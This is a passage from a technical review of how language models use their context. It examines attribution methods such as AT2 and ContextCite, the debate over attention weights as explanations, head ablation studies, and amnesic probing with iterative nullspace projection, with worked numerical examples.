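Cohen-Wang and colleagues use two measures, both from *ContextCite*. The top-$k$ drop is the fall in the answer's log-probability when the $k$ highest-scoring sources are removed together. If the answer's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the drop is about 2.2. A larger drop means the method found text that influences the answer more.

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) measures how well the sources' scores predict the effects of random deletions. It is the rank correlation, across deletions, between the sum of the remaining sources' scores and the answer's actual probability. Suppose three sentences have scores of 3, 1 and 0. The remaining scores add up to 1 without the first sentence, 3 without the second, and 0 without either. If the answer's probabilities in these cases are 0.3, 0.8 and 0.1, they are in the same order as the sums, so the LDS is 1.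 If the probabilities are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.3, the LDS is 0.5.

The main tests used Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini on four datasets of summaries and questions, with 400 examples from each. A further test traced a reasoning model's final responses back to its written reasoning. AT2 consistently beat the averaged-attention and gradient baselines on both measures. The gradient baseline estimates how much a tiny change to each input token would alter the answer's log-probability. AT2 also did about as well as surrogates that Cohen-Wang and colleagues fitted separately to each example by making many deletions. This held even for Phi-3.5-mini, where averaged attention did poorly.

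The coefficients carry over to new material. AT2 performed similarly whether its training examples came from the task at hand or from a general collection of instructions. It also worked on whole sentences after training only on single tokens. Training takes about 64,000 passes through the model, but scoring an answer afterwards takes less than half the time of one pass. After about 2,000 answers, AT2 has therefore used less computation in total than making 32 deletions for every answer.

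Some of AT2's lead over attention and gradients is unsurprising, since only AT2 learned from the kind of deletion that the LDS measures. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) makes this point about such measures in general. It also reports the LDS of ContextCite, which fits a separate linear model to each example. With Llama 3 8B, ContextCite scored 0.97 on questions about a single article and 0.87 on HotpotQA, where the answer depends on several documents. Adding up the separate effects of sentences is probably a worse approximation when the answer depends on a combination of them.

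Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tested AT2 by pruning the context. On 4,000 HotpotQA questions, they had the model answer from all the passages, kept only those with the highest AT2 scores, and had it answer again. The second answers were better, and the gain was larger than with averaged attention or with a separate surrogate fitted to 32 deletions, although this version of AT2 had been trained on HotpotQA. Giving the model only the two passages that contain the evidence also improved its answers substantially.

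It is a little odd that this helps when the first answer is wrong, because a perfect contributive method would keep the passages that led to the mistake. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe a limitation that may explain this. Attention serves the model's whole prediction, including likely words that the model doesn't write. If the model gives "Norwood" a probability of 0.5 and "Adelaide" 0.4, its attention probably covers the evidence for both. This makes AT2 less accurate at explaining why the model wrote "Norwood", but AT2 may keep the passage that the second attempt needs.

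### When two sentences say the same thing

Suppose sentences A and B both give the year a bridge opened, and either is enough for the model to answer. The model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 if at least one of them remains in the prompt and 0.1 if neither does. The last column of the table shows a case where the model needs both sentences, as with the two facts about Norwood and Adelaide.

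| | Either is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Probability with A and B | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Probability with A only | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Probability with B only | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Probability with neither | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Drop when A alone is deleted | 0 | 0.8 |
| Weight of A in a linear fit over all four subsets | 0.4 | 0.4 |

If either sentence is enough, deleting one at a time gives both a score of 0, as if the model had ignored them. A linear fit does better. With all four subsets counting equally, the weight of A is the average probability with A minus the average without it:

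$$w_A = \frac{0.9+0.9}{2} - \frac{0.9+0.1}{2} = 0.4$$

B gets 0.4 for the same reason. But the fit then predicts that deleting A alone will lower the probability by 0.4, when it has no effect. The fit also gives the same weights when both sentences are needed, so we can't distinguish the two cases from the weights alone. Deleting A alone, B alone, and then both would distinguish them. ContextCite and AT2 use logits instead, which gives different numbers but has the same problem.

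More copies make the linear fit worse. With $m$ copies, A changes the answer only when the other $m-1$ are missing, so its weight is $0.8/2^{m-1}$. If five sentences give the year, each gets a weight of 0.05. The Shapley value averages a sentence's contribution over all orders of adding the sentences. It falls more slowly, to $0.8/m$, or 0.16 for five copies. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) compares Shapley values with leave-one-out for selecting context and finds leave-one-out reasonable when computation is limited, but less accurate and less robust.

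*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under a smoothness condition, the effects of all single deletions can be estimated to a given accuracy with a number of model evaluations that doesn't grow with the length of the prompt. But even perfect estimates wouldn't help in the example above, where the effect of deleting either sentence alone is 0.

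Such repetition is common in long documents. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, examined questions about reports, papers and other long files with charts and tables. In 19.5% of the questions from one benchmark, a required fact also appeared outside the places annotators had marked. In a separate set of questions with such copies, they hid the marked places from four models, then hid every copy as well. The models still gave 76% to 94% of their correct answers after the first step, but only 20% to 53% after the second. For roughly half of the correct answers, hiding only the marked places would wrongly suggest that the answer didn't depend on the fact. These shares are uncertain because each model contributed only 25 to 32 answers.

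Yuan and colleagues also ran ContextCite on the text of these documents. When a copy was present, the marked place received about a third of the score it received in documents without copies. The marked place and its copies together received about as much as a single place normally does, so the score was split among them.

Removing every copy of a piece of information from the prompt can't show which copy the model used. If passages A and B contain the same information, the answer looks the same whether the model took it from A, B or both. Attention might give a hint if the model attends to A and not B, but that again assumes that attention shows what the model used.

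If a model has memorised a passage's content, deleting the passage from the prompt does not remove that content from the model. Trinh and colleagues fine-tuned three models on documents about cybersecurity and compared attribution scores before and after. With the three methods that score a sentence by the answer's probability, scores tended to fall after fine-tuning. The rankings also changed, with an overlap of 0.34 to 0.56 on a scale where 1 means identical. A comparison with a model fine-tuned on unrelated documents would show how much of this change comes from fine-tuning in general. Trinh and colleagues also tried to tell from the scores whether a passage's content was already in the model's weights, but the best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

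They treat the lower scores as a failure of attribution. But if a model gives the same answer without a sentence, a low score correctly shows that the model didn't need the sentence, though it may still have used it. Replacing a fact in the sentence, such as the bridge's opening year, could reveal that use even when deleting the sentence changes nothing. A changed answer after deletion is therefore stronger evidence that the model used the sentence than an unchanged answer is that it didn't.

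### Causal evidence sets

One way to handle copies is to look for sets of sentences that are enough for the answer, instead of scoring sentences one at a time. Allchin calls a set sufficient if the model still answers correctly when it can attend only to that set and the question. The minimal sufficient sets are {A} and {B} if either sentence is enough, and just {A, B} if both are needed. This method therefore separates the two cases that the linear fit does not separate.

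Allchin tested the idea on small transformers, using artificial texts of 32 blocks with one record in each. He wrote the texts, so he knew which records determined the answer. He calls these records the causal evidence set once masking has confirmed that they are sufficient. In one task, several records gave values for the same key and only the last was current. For all five models, the blocks that received 90% of the attention at the answer included at least one outdated record in every example. It took 13 to 15 blocks to cover that much attention, while the sets Allchin measured by masking averaged about 1.5 blocks.

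In another task, one record pointed to a second, which pointed to a third that held the answer. Allchin trained small networks to choose three blocks to keep, then had the original model answer from those blocks alone. Accuracy was at least 99% when the networks learned from causal evidence sets, but ranged from 36% to 98% when they learned to imitate the model's attention at the answer, depending on which of four models supplied the attention. The worst networks kept the first and third records and dropped the second. The models had followed the pointers at earlier positions, so attention at the answer showed where they read the value but not always which records had led them to it.

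Larger models showed a similar mismatch between attention and use. Allchin gave them sentences in which later facts replaced earlier ones. Yi-1.5-9B answered every question correctly, and blocking the current fact always changed its answer, but on 72% of the questions an outdated fact received more attention than the current one. Gemma-2-9B was right only 56% of the time. Keeping only two well-chosen facts raised this to at least 98%, so the outdated facts had been causing errors. These comparisons pool attention over heads, and a probe that weights heads separately might predict use better.

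When no one knows in advance which records are evidence for the answer, researchers can estimate this by deleting text. Allchin blocks each record in turn and labels it as evidence if blocking it lowers the answer's log-probability by at least 0.25. If no record meets that threshold, he labels every record that is sufficient by itself, which catches copies of the same evidence. On the artificial tasks, these labels matched the known evidence in 87% of examples. The method fails when a text combines copies with chains of facts, because there may be no single record in such a chain that is necessary or sufficient.

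He also tried a version of this on ordinary passages from SQuAD, replacing the true answers with false ones so that the model couldn't rely on memory. Blocking one sentence at a time identified the sentence containing the evidence in 92% of examples. A selector trained on the labels this produced reached 47% accuracy, compared with 35% for one that imitated attention and 64% for the model with the whole passage.

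Sentinel could use the same procedure to label what its 0.5B model needs instead of where the answer appears. This would take little compute, since labelling 2,000 examples of 16 records each with a 3B model took Allchin 17 minutes on one consumer graphics card.

### Unusual inputs and hidden routes

Deleting text can create inputs unlike those the model normally receives, so the model may respond to the damage as well as to the missing information. AT2's training, for example, removes about half of all tokens, which leaves fragments. Yuan and colleagues measured the effect of this damage by hiding random lines with the same total area as the evidence, which changed the results by 3.7% to 10.1%. Hiding every copy of the evidence had a much larger effect, but a small drop after a deletion could come from the disruption alone.

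Keeping only a few sentences has a similar problem. When Allchin hid the rest of a chain, his models often copied the one value that remained. The last record then seemed sufficient, although the models had needed the earlier records to find that record in the full text. A sufficient set can therefore be smaller than the set of sentences the model used.

The result also depends on what is measured. If a model's answer repeats a sentence's wording, such as "opened to traffic in 1932", deleting the sentence could make that phrase much less likely even if the model would still give the same year. Checking whether a new answer is correct, as Trinh and colleagues do, avoids this problem but misses effects too small to change whether the answer is correct.

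Deleting a sentence, like any edit to the text, measures its influence on the answer but not how its content reached the answer. AT2 has this limitation too, because its training always removes text from all heads at once. Its coefficients can therefore predict which text the model uses even if some of the heads with the largest coefficients carry none of that text's content.

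## Changing the attention weights

Deleting a sentence can show that a model needs it, but an attention probe takes only attention weights as input. Those weights could predict where the answer is without affecting what the model writes. To test whether they affect the output, researchers change the weights without changing the text.

### The dispute of 2019

Jain and Wallace (2019) ran the best-known tests in *Attention is not Explanation*. In their main models, a recurrent network processes the words of a text in order and produces a hidden state for each. A single attention layer takes a weighted average of these states, and a classifier predicts a label from that average. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if the weights explain a prediction, different weights should lead to a different prediction.

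In "Attention is not Explanation", Jain and Wallace first shuffled the weights among the words of each text 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. Then they searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the output by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. In one film review, the model attended strongly to "waste" and gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive. Weights that favoured "was" gave the same probability, and shuffling changed the output by a median of 0.006. Every dataset had many such cases, including texts where one word received most of the attention.

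Diabetes was an exception. When the model inferred from hospital notes that a patient had the disease, changing the attention weights changed the prediction considerably. Jain and Wallace suspect this is because a few words in those notes are nearly conclusive evidence of diabetes.

The form of the classifier helps to explain both results. For a yes-or-no label, it computes

$$\hat{y} = \sigma\Big(\sum_t \alpha_t\, s_t\Big), \qquad s_t = \theta^\top h_t$$

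Here $h_t$ is the hidden state of word $t$ and $\theta$ holds the classifier's parameters, so $s_t$ is the score that the word would produce alone. The output depends only on the weighted average of the scores. If the recurrent network has spread the information that determines the class across a whole review, and every word scores about −4.6, any set of weights gives an output of about 0.01. If instead one word in a hospital note scores 5 and all the others score −1, a weight of 0.9 on that word gives 0.99, and moving all the attention to other words gives 0.27. Attention therefore matters when the scores differ, and a shuffling test that finds no effect may only show that the scores are similar.

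Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set chosen attention weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1 and checked whether the predicted class changed. Some of their models attend to the sentences of a text, usually ten or fewer. In the recurrent version of these models, zeroing the largest weight nearly always affected the output more than zeroing a random one, but in 84% to 90% of the texts, neither changed the predicted class.

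They also removed weights one after another until the model's predicted class changed. If large weights mark the important inputs, removing the largest first should take few steps. Removing the weights with the largest gradients first often took fewer. For every model with an encoder, which adds context to each word before the attention layer, the gradient ranking was faster in at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention ranking was. In models without an encoder, the attention ranking did about as well as the gradient ranking or better.

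Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019). A model computes its attention weights from its hidden states, using parameters trained together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace replaced the weights separately for each text, so they did not show that any trained model would produce the alternative weights. They also did not measure how much attention varies between ordinary training runs, so it is hard to say how unusual the alternatives are.

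Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests:

- Replace the learned weights with uniform ones and see whether the model gets worse.
- Train the model from several random starting points and measure how much its attention varies.
- Train a whole second model to match the first one's predictions while attending differently.
- Give fixed attention weights to a simpler model that processes each word separately, and see whether they help it.

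They could train models with quite different attention weights, but those weights did poorly on the last test. They concluded that the earlier experiments had not ruled out attention as one explanation of a prediction, even if it is not the only one.

*Staying True to Your Word* (2020) describes a weakness in the third test. A second model trained to copy the first one's predictions, including its mistakes, will tend to rely on the same patterns in the data, which limits how differently it can attend. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried the same training on question answering and on judging whether one sentence follows from another, and it did not produce different attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter had also noted that shuffling the weights did change the output on questions about CNN articles. The case against attention may therefore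 be weaker for finding an answer in a text than for classifying a whole review, though failing to find different attention weights doesn't prove that none exist.

The debate is unresolved. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) finds no definitive theoretical support for either position. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (Naim and Asher, 2024) argues that formal arguments against using attention as an explanation are mistaken. It computes "efficient attention", which keeps only the components of the attention matrix that have an effect, and finds that it plays a causal role in tasks that require context.

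Separating the effective part of the attention weights from the rest is useful because the weights can change without changing the head's output. Suppose a head attends to 1,000 tokens and its value vectors have 64 entries. The output stays the same if the changes to the weights sum to zero and their effects cancel in each of the 64 entries. These are 65 conditions on 1,000 numbers, so the weights can vary in at least 935 independent directions without affecting the output, as long as none of them falls below zero.

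The 2019 experiments don't carry over directly to today's language models. In the models Jain and Wallace studied, everything the classifier received passed through one set of attention weights. A transformer has hundreds of heads, and each adds to a hidden state that already contains information. Other heads may compensate for a change in one head, or later layers may amplify it. Serrano and Smith did not test models with multiple heads, and they warn that a change in the predicted class is too coarse a measure for models that choose among thousands of words.

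### What a head passes on

Large weights can also mislead because they leave out the value vectors that a head multiplies them by. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020), Kobayashi and colleagues therefore measure the length of the product:

$$\lVert \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j)\rVert = \alpha_{ij}\,\lVert f(x_j)\rVert$$

The vector $f(x_j)$ is token $j$'s value vector after the output matrix maps it back to the hidden state's size. By this measure, an attention sink with a weight of 0.9 can contribute less than a token with a weight of 0.1.

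Length alone can mislead too, because a long vector may point in a direction that has nothing to do with the answer. Suppose the first token gets a weight of 0.9, two tokens in the passage about the bridge share the remaining 0.1, and the model has to choose between "1932" and "1923". The last two columns show how much of each vector favours "1932", before and after multiplying by the weight:

| Token | Weight | Length of vector | Weight × length | Part favouring "1932" | Contribution to the choice |
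|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.90 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |
| "opened" | 0.08 | 5 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| "1932" | 0.02 | 5 | 0.10 | 4 | 0.08 |

The first token has the largest weight and "opened" contributes the longest vector, but only "1932" directly affects the choice of year. The last column leaves out indirect effects, and later layers could use what the head took from "opened".

The gradient test that Clark and colleagues ran on BERT's separator tokens takes direction into account. If $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to what the head adds at position $i$, then

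$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \alpha_{ij}} = g_i^\top f(x_j)$$

The gradient for a token's attention weight is close to zero if the token's vector is short or points in a direction that has little effect on the model's output. Either would explain the very small gradients for separators.

However, the formula changes one weight while keeping the others fixed, which a softmax can't do. Blocking the first token in the table would increase the other two weights tenfold, to 0.8 and 0.2, and raise the contribution to the choice from 0.08 to 0.8. Attention to an empty token can therefore matter because it keeps the rest of the head's output small. A probe that reads a large weight on such a token may be detecting something that affects the output but isn't a source of content.

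### Mixing across layers

After a few layers, each position holds information about other tokens as well as its own. Clark and colleagues found heads in BERT's lower layers that give at most about 10% of their attention to any single word, so each head's output is roughly an average over the sentence. A later head that attends to "bridge" may therefore be collecting information about the year from elsewhere in the sentence.

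The clearest evidence that mixing information across words matters comes from the older models. Jain and Wallace ranked the words in film reviews by attention and by gradient. The average rank correlation was 0.37 with a recurrent encoder and about 0.65 with one that processes each word separately. Serrano and Smith found a similar pattern when they set attention weights to zero. Their recurrent models often predicted the same class until most of the weights had been zeroed. Models whose encoder looked only at neighbouring words changed their prediction sooner, and models without an encoder changed sooner still. The recurrent networks had apparently copied the decisive information to many positions, so it was still available after the most attended positions were removed.

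Transformers can route information in the same way, as in the earlier examples with line breaks and full stops. Suppose that in an early layer, 0.7 of the attention from the full stop after "The bridge opened in 1932" goes to the year. Suppose also that in a later layer, 0.6 of the attention from the last token of the prompt goes to the full stop and 0.05 goes to the year. Multiplying the weights along the indirect route gives 0.42, more than eight times the direct weight. The product is only a rough guide because it ignores the value vectors and the feed-forward networks in between.

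### More attention to function words

Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, changed attention weights in models that write text from left to right. They asked whether articles, prepositions and punctuation marks help a model carry information across a clause. These tokens matter to some extent, since replacing the prepositions before a word lowered its probability in OPT-1.3B by 0.06 to 0.10. For most distances beyond 15 tokens, this drop was larger than the one from replacing the same number of content words.

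To test whether attention to these tokens was responsible, Dangal and Shakya added a constant $\delta$ to their scores before the softmax, in every head of every layer. If a head gives a share $m$ of its attention to function words, the new share is

$$m' = \frac{m\,e^{\delta}}{1-m+m\,e^{\delta}}$$

With the largest constant they used, $\delta = 2$, a share of 0.30 would become 0.76. They report that average attention to function words five tokens back rose by 16% in OPT-1.3B and 24% in Llama 3.2 1B. The effects on the models were mostly absent or small:

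| Model | Runs | Effect of raising attention to function words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 10 | No significant improvement |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2 | No significant improvement |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2 | Worse by up to 5.0 points |
| OPT-1.3B | 5 | Better by 1.6 points on average at 10–30 tokens, worse by 0.3 at 40–90 |

Dangal and Shakya conclude that function words contribute through what their hidden states contain, not through the attention they receive. Their experiment doesn't fully support this, because they only raised attention. The model may already extract all the useful information from these tokens, in which case lowering attention might hurt performance even though raising it wouldn't help. Because they changed every head together, gains from some heads could also have cancelled out losses from others.

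The evidence is also thin in places. The Llama models had only two runs each, and no model was larger than 3.2 billion parameters. Dangal and Shakya checked the rise in attention only at a distance of five tokens, while many of the null results concern distances of 40 to 90. They point out that the added constant may have had less effect at those longer distances.

The reported rise is surprisingly small. By the formula, a rise of about 20% at $\delta = 2$ would mean function words already had about 80% of a head's attention. The starting value for OPT (0.0113) also equals its average attention to all tokens at that distance, so the check may have included other words. If so, attention to function words rose by more than reported, and the null results would be more striking.

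A more serious problem is that the outcome measure is unclear. The paper reports its results in points of "degradation", but its only formula for degradation describes how attention falls with distance. Dangal and Shakya call the effects behavioural, so they presumably measured the models' predictions, though they give no formula for this. If they used the attention formula, the experiment did not test whether the models' output changed.

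They also compared how well models find a name among several similar facts, and argue that average attention doesn't predict success. Their own figures partly contradict this. At a distance of 80 tokens, attention had fallen by 82% in OPT, 90% in Llama 3.2 1B and 92% in GPT-2. OPT ranked the right name above three distractors in 84% of trials, Llama in 58.5% and GPT-2 in 10%, so the models that kept more attention did better. The three models differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't establish a link between attention and success, but it isn't evidence against one either.

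### Blocking and copying attention

Other experiments change the attention from one particular part of the input to another, and some have large effects. In *METER*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-4B on multiple-choice questions about causes and effects in a passage. They marked the evidence for each question, then zeroed the attention weights from the answer options to that evidence.

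On questions about a cause or effect stated in the passage, blocking attention from the answer options to the evidence in layers 1 to 24 lowered accuracy from 82.7% to 57.9%. Blocking it from layer 25 on had no effect. The necessary information had evidently reached the options by then, as one would expect from mixing across layers. A probe could still detect attention to the evidence in those later layers, even though these answers didn't depend on it.

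The same masking had little effect on two harder kinds of question, about the result of a new action and about what would have happened if the past had been different. On the first kind, accuracy stayed at about 53%. Li and colleagues infer that the model answers such questions from general knowledge rather than the passage. That is possible, but information from the passage could also reach the answer by other routes, such as through the tokens of the question, which comes between the passage and the options in their prompts. Even on the easier questions, the masked model scored far above the 20% expected from guessing.

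The paper doesn't report masking an equally long irrelevant part of the passage, which would show how much harm comes from masking itself. Masking in later layers has no effect, which is somewhat reassuring, but damage in early layers could affect more of the computation.

While METER's masking removes attention, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* that supplying the right attention can create an ability. They worked with Pythia, a family of models whose developers saved copies throughout training. In one task, the prompt counts from 1 to 9, then from 1 to 8, and the model should continue with 9. The probability of the right answer stayed low for most of training, then rose abruptly between two saved copies.

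Baherwani and colleagues ran the earlier copy on this prompt but gave one head the attention weights it had in the later copy. They repeated this for every head and picked the 16 whose new weights raised the probability of the right answer most. Replacing the weights in all 16 together recovered most of the improvement. In the repetition task, one of the important heads attended to the previous token and another to the token to be copied.

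This is the most direct evidence that the numbers an attention probe reads can affect the output, because the earlier copy kept all its own parameters. The value vectors in later layers could change, but only because of the new attention. However, each main test uses a single prompt, and the researchers chose the heads by their effect on that same prompt, so the share recovered is probably somewhat too high. The study also tested only models with at most 410 million parameters.

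### Separating the weights from the content

Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, removed the outputs of whole attention heads from Pythia-410M, which has 384 heads. Each prompt contains 200 symbols, either 50 Bs and 150 Cs or the reverse, followed by 50 As and a request to choose between the words "various" and "successful", neither of which is correct. The researchers measured how much the model's preference between the two words depends on the balance of Bs and Cs, then searched for a small set of heads that carries this count effect.

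They set the outputs of each set of heads to zero at the last token. They also tried replacing only the heads' attention weights, or only the content the heads pass on, with those from the opposite count. In the last two columns, 1 means the replacement reproduces the count effect exactly and 0 means it has no effect.

| Order of symbols | Heads removed | Effect removed (%) | Effect removed by random heads (%) | Attention replaced | Content replaced |
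|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bs first | 1 | 90.6 | 2.0 | 0.35 | 0.88 |
| Cs first | 12 | 65.5 | 4.3 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Alternating | 3 | 91.6 | 6.1 | 0.12 | 0.92 |
| Random | about 7 | 86.6 | 6.9 | 0.18 | 0.85 |

The random heads come from the same layers and account for far less of the effect. The last two columns separate the effect of a head's attention from that of its content, which masking retrieval heads does not do. In three of the four orders, the content matters much more than where the heads attend. In the fourth, where the Cs come first, changing the attention reproduces more of the effect than changing the content. Each row of these two columns covers one to three representative heads, and the two numbers don't have to add up to 1.

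Removing a head's output therefore can't show that its attention weights carry the information. With alternating symbols, a probe trained on the three heads' attention would miss most of what the heads contribute to the count effect, even though the model depends on the heads.

The heads also matter outside these artificial prompts. The researchers gave the model 16 short reports on questions such as whether an item is open or closed, and asked which state had more support. The model was right 77.2% of the time. Removing eight heads chosen only on symbolic prompts with yes-or-no answers lowered its accuracy by 8.2 percentage points. Removing random heads from the same layers lowered it by 0.8 points, and removing heads chosen on reports of this kind lowered it by 15.2. The shared heads may weigh evidence, or they may help to write "yes" or "no".

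Choosing heads by the length of their output vectors worked badly. These heads scored 0.45 to 0.61 out of 2 on a measure that adds the effect removed to the effect reproduced, while heads from the main search scored 1.41 to 1.88. Value norms correct one fault of attention weights, but they don't identify the heads that matter for a given answer.

Some attention clearly matters, but totals and averages are a poor guide to which attention matters. When the Bs come first, one head accounts for about nine tenths of the count effect. If that head moved half of its attention from one symbol to another, the average over all 384 heads would change by only 0.0013. A probe with a separate coefficient for each head can detect such a shift, but it learns those coefficients from labels, not from the effect of changing the attention weights.

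## Removing the information a probe found

Besides editing the text or the attention weights, researchers can edit a hidden state to remove the information a probe found there. For example, if a probe can identify a word's part of speech from its hidden state, they remove the part of the state that the probe relies on, run the rest of the model, and check whether the model's predictions get worse.

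Almost all of this evidence comes from probes on hidden states. A linear probe on a hidden state corresponds to one direction in that state, which a short calculation can remove. A probe on attention weights has no such direction. Sentinel's probe, for example, adds up attention shares from 336 heads in 24 layers, and no single vector inside the model contains that sum.

### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed grammatical information from BERT and measured how well it could still predict words. They train a linear probe with coefficients $w$ to predict a property, then project every hidden state $h$ onto the space at right angles to $w$:

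$$h' = h - \frac{w^\top h}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

After the projection, $w^\top h' = 0$ for every hidden state, so the probe gives them all the same score. Suppose a hidden state has two entries, (2, 1), and the probe's coefficients are (1, 0). Then $w^\top h$ is 2, and the projection gives (0, 1). A state of (−2, 1) also becomes (0, 1). The probe can no longer distinguish the two states, but the second entry is unchanged.

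One projection is rarely enough, because other directions may carry the same information. Elazar and colleagues therefore use iterative nullspace projection (INLP). They train a new probe on the projected states, remove the information it found, and repeat until a new probe's accuracy is no more than one percentage point above that of always predicting the most common label. Each round removes about as many directions as the property has labels.

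Any damage to a hidden state can lower the model's accuracy, so the main control removes the same number of random directions. The table shows the results for BERT's last layer when BERT is given the whole sentence, including the word it has to predict. With nothing removed, it predicts 94% of words correctly.

| Property | Most common label (%) | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Words right, random removal (%) | Words right, INLP (%) |
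|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 11.4 | 76.0 | 738 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 13.2 | 89.5 | 585 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 31.8 | 92.3 | 264 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Named entity | 86.1 | 93.5 | 133 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3 | 85.1 | 36 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| End of a phrase | 58.5 | 83.1 | 22 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

Removing information about the 12 parts of speech lowers BERT's score by about 32 points, while removing random directions lowers it by fewer than five. The result for grammatical relations is much weaker evidence, because removing 738 directions from BERT's 768-entry hidden states leaves very little information of any kind.

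Probes find the start and end of phrases far more often than chance, yet removing this information doesn't reduce BERT's accuracy. A probe can therefore decode information from the last layer that the final prediction doesn't need, though BERT may have used that information in an earlier layer.

Elazar and colleagues report that a property's probe accuracy did not correlate with how much word prediction worsened when the property was removed. The rank correlation across the six properties had a magnitude of about 0.09 (p = 0.87). But six properties are too few to rule out a fairly strong relationship, and raw accuracy is a poor way to compare them. The named-entity probe has the highest accuracy mainly because one label covers 86% of the words. If we rank the properties by how much the probe improves on always guessing the most common label, the correlation with the loss in word prediction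 rises to 0.77. The phrase-boundary result is therefore better evidence against inferring use from probe accuracy than the overall correlation.

BERT was trained to predict hidden words. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, accuracy was 57% before anything was removed. Removing information about the 12 parts of speech lowered it to 33.3%, while removing random directions lowered it to 54.6%. Removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy in this setup by about one point more than random removal did. For grammatical relations, INLP removed everything in the hidden states, so the result was identical to that of random removal.

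The kind of mistake BERT made is more convincing than the number of mistakes. A model that has lost part-of-speech information should choose words of the wrong class, and BERT did. Where it had predicted "and", "of" and "a", it now predicted "rotate", "say" and "final". Among 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, it predicted a noun or a verb 200 times before the removal and 3,982 times afterwards. Accuracy fell from 82% to 17% on determiners, but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. Knowing the part of speech narrows the choice much more for determiners, because there are few of them and thousands of nouns.

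### When the probe picks up something else

If a probe relies on features other than the target property, projection can remove those features too. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) shows that INLP can delete features the model needs along with the target property.

Suppose the first entry of a hidden state encodes the property to remove, and the second encodes something the model needs for its task. If the two tend to go together in the training data, the probe may learn coefficients of (0.8, 0.6) instead of (1, 0):

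| Hidden state | After removing (1, 0) | After removing (0.8, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.24, −0.32) |
| (−2, 1) | (0, 1) | (−1.2, 1.6) |

A model that answers "yes" whenever the second entry is positive never uses the first entry, and it should answer "yes" in both cases. After the slanted projection, it answers "no" to the first state. Amnesic probing would count that error as evidence that the model used the property, but the model's answers depend on the property only after the projection.

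Kumar and colleagues prove that a slanted probe can arise even when the first entry alone gives perfect accuracy. This happens because many probes, including logistic regression trained for long enough without a penalty, end up with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the classes. If the hardest examples are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), a boundary based on the first entry alone lies 1 unit from each, and a diagonal boundary lies 1.41 units from each.

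Kumar and colleagues tested this on real text by training classifiers not to use a given property, which they did by keeping that property constant in the training data. One classifier predicted whether a sentence contradicts another, and the property was the presence of negation words such as "never", which are common in contradictions. Removing negation should not have affected this classifier, but whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used for INLP, its accuracy fell to that of random guessing.

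Stopping INLP early didn't prevent the classifier from starting to use the property being removed. Kumar and colleagues tested this on an artificial dataset where the task was to detect number words and the property was sentence length. The original classifier ignored length. When they stopped INLP as soon as accuracy began to fall, changing the length of a sentence shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points.

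Removing random directions doesn't guard against this error, since random directions seldom line up with the features a task needs. Elazar and colleagues use a second, more relevant control, in which they give the removed labels back to the model as extra inputs and retrain its last step. If INLP removed only the property, accuracy should recover. For the 12 parts of speech it recovered to 97%, although retraining alone adds three or four points. For grammatical relations it reached only 74%, so INLP had removed more than the labels. But if a label is strongly correlated with the right answer, giving it back raises accuracy regardless of what else INLP removed.

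### Complete and selective interventions

An intervention should change all of the model's information about the target property and none about anything else. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, call these requirements completeness and selectivity. (Hewitt and Liang's selectivity, which compares a probe's accuracy on real and arbitrary labels, is a different measure.)

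To measure them, Canby and colleagues train separate validation probes on data that the intervention didn't use. Let $\hat{P}$ be a validation probe's probabilities for the target property after the intervention, and $P^*$ the probabilities it should give. If the property has $k$ possible values and the aim is to remove it, $P^*$ is $1/k$ for each value, and

$$\text{completeness} = 1 - \frac{k}{k-1}\,\delta(\hat{P}, P^*)$$

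Here $\delta$ is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. If the aim is to switch the property to another value, $P^*$ puts all the probability on that value and the factor $k/(k-1)$ is omitted. Selectivity is 1 when the validation probe for an untargeted property gives the same probabilities before and after the intervention, and falls towards 0 as the probabilities diverge. Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, so an intervention that does nothing has low reliability even though its selectivity is 1.

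The test case was BERT's choice of verb form in sentences such as "the boy with the keys locks the door". The target was whether the subject is singular or plural, and the untargeted property was the number of the noun just before the verb. These are results for the last layer:

| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | Removes the property | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
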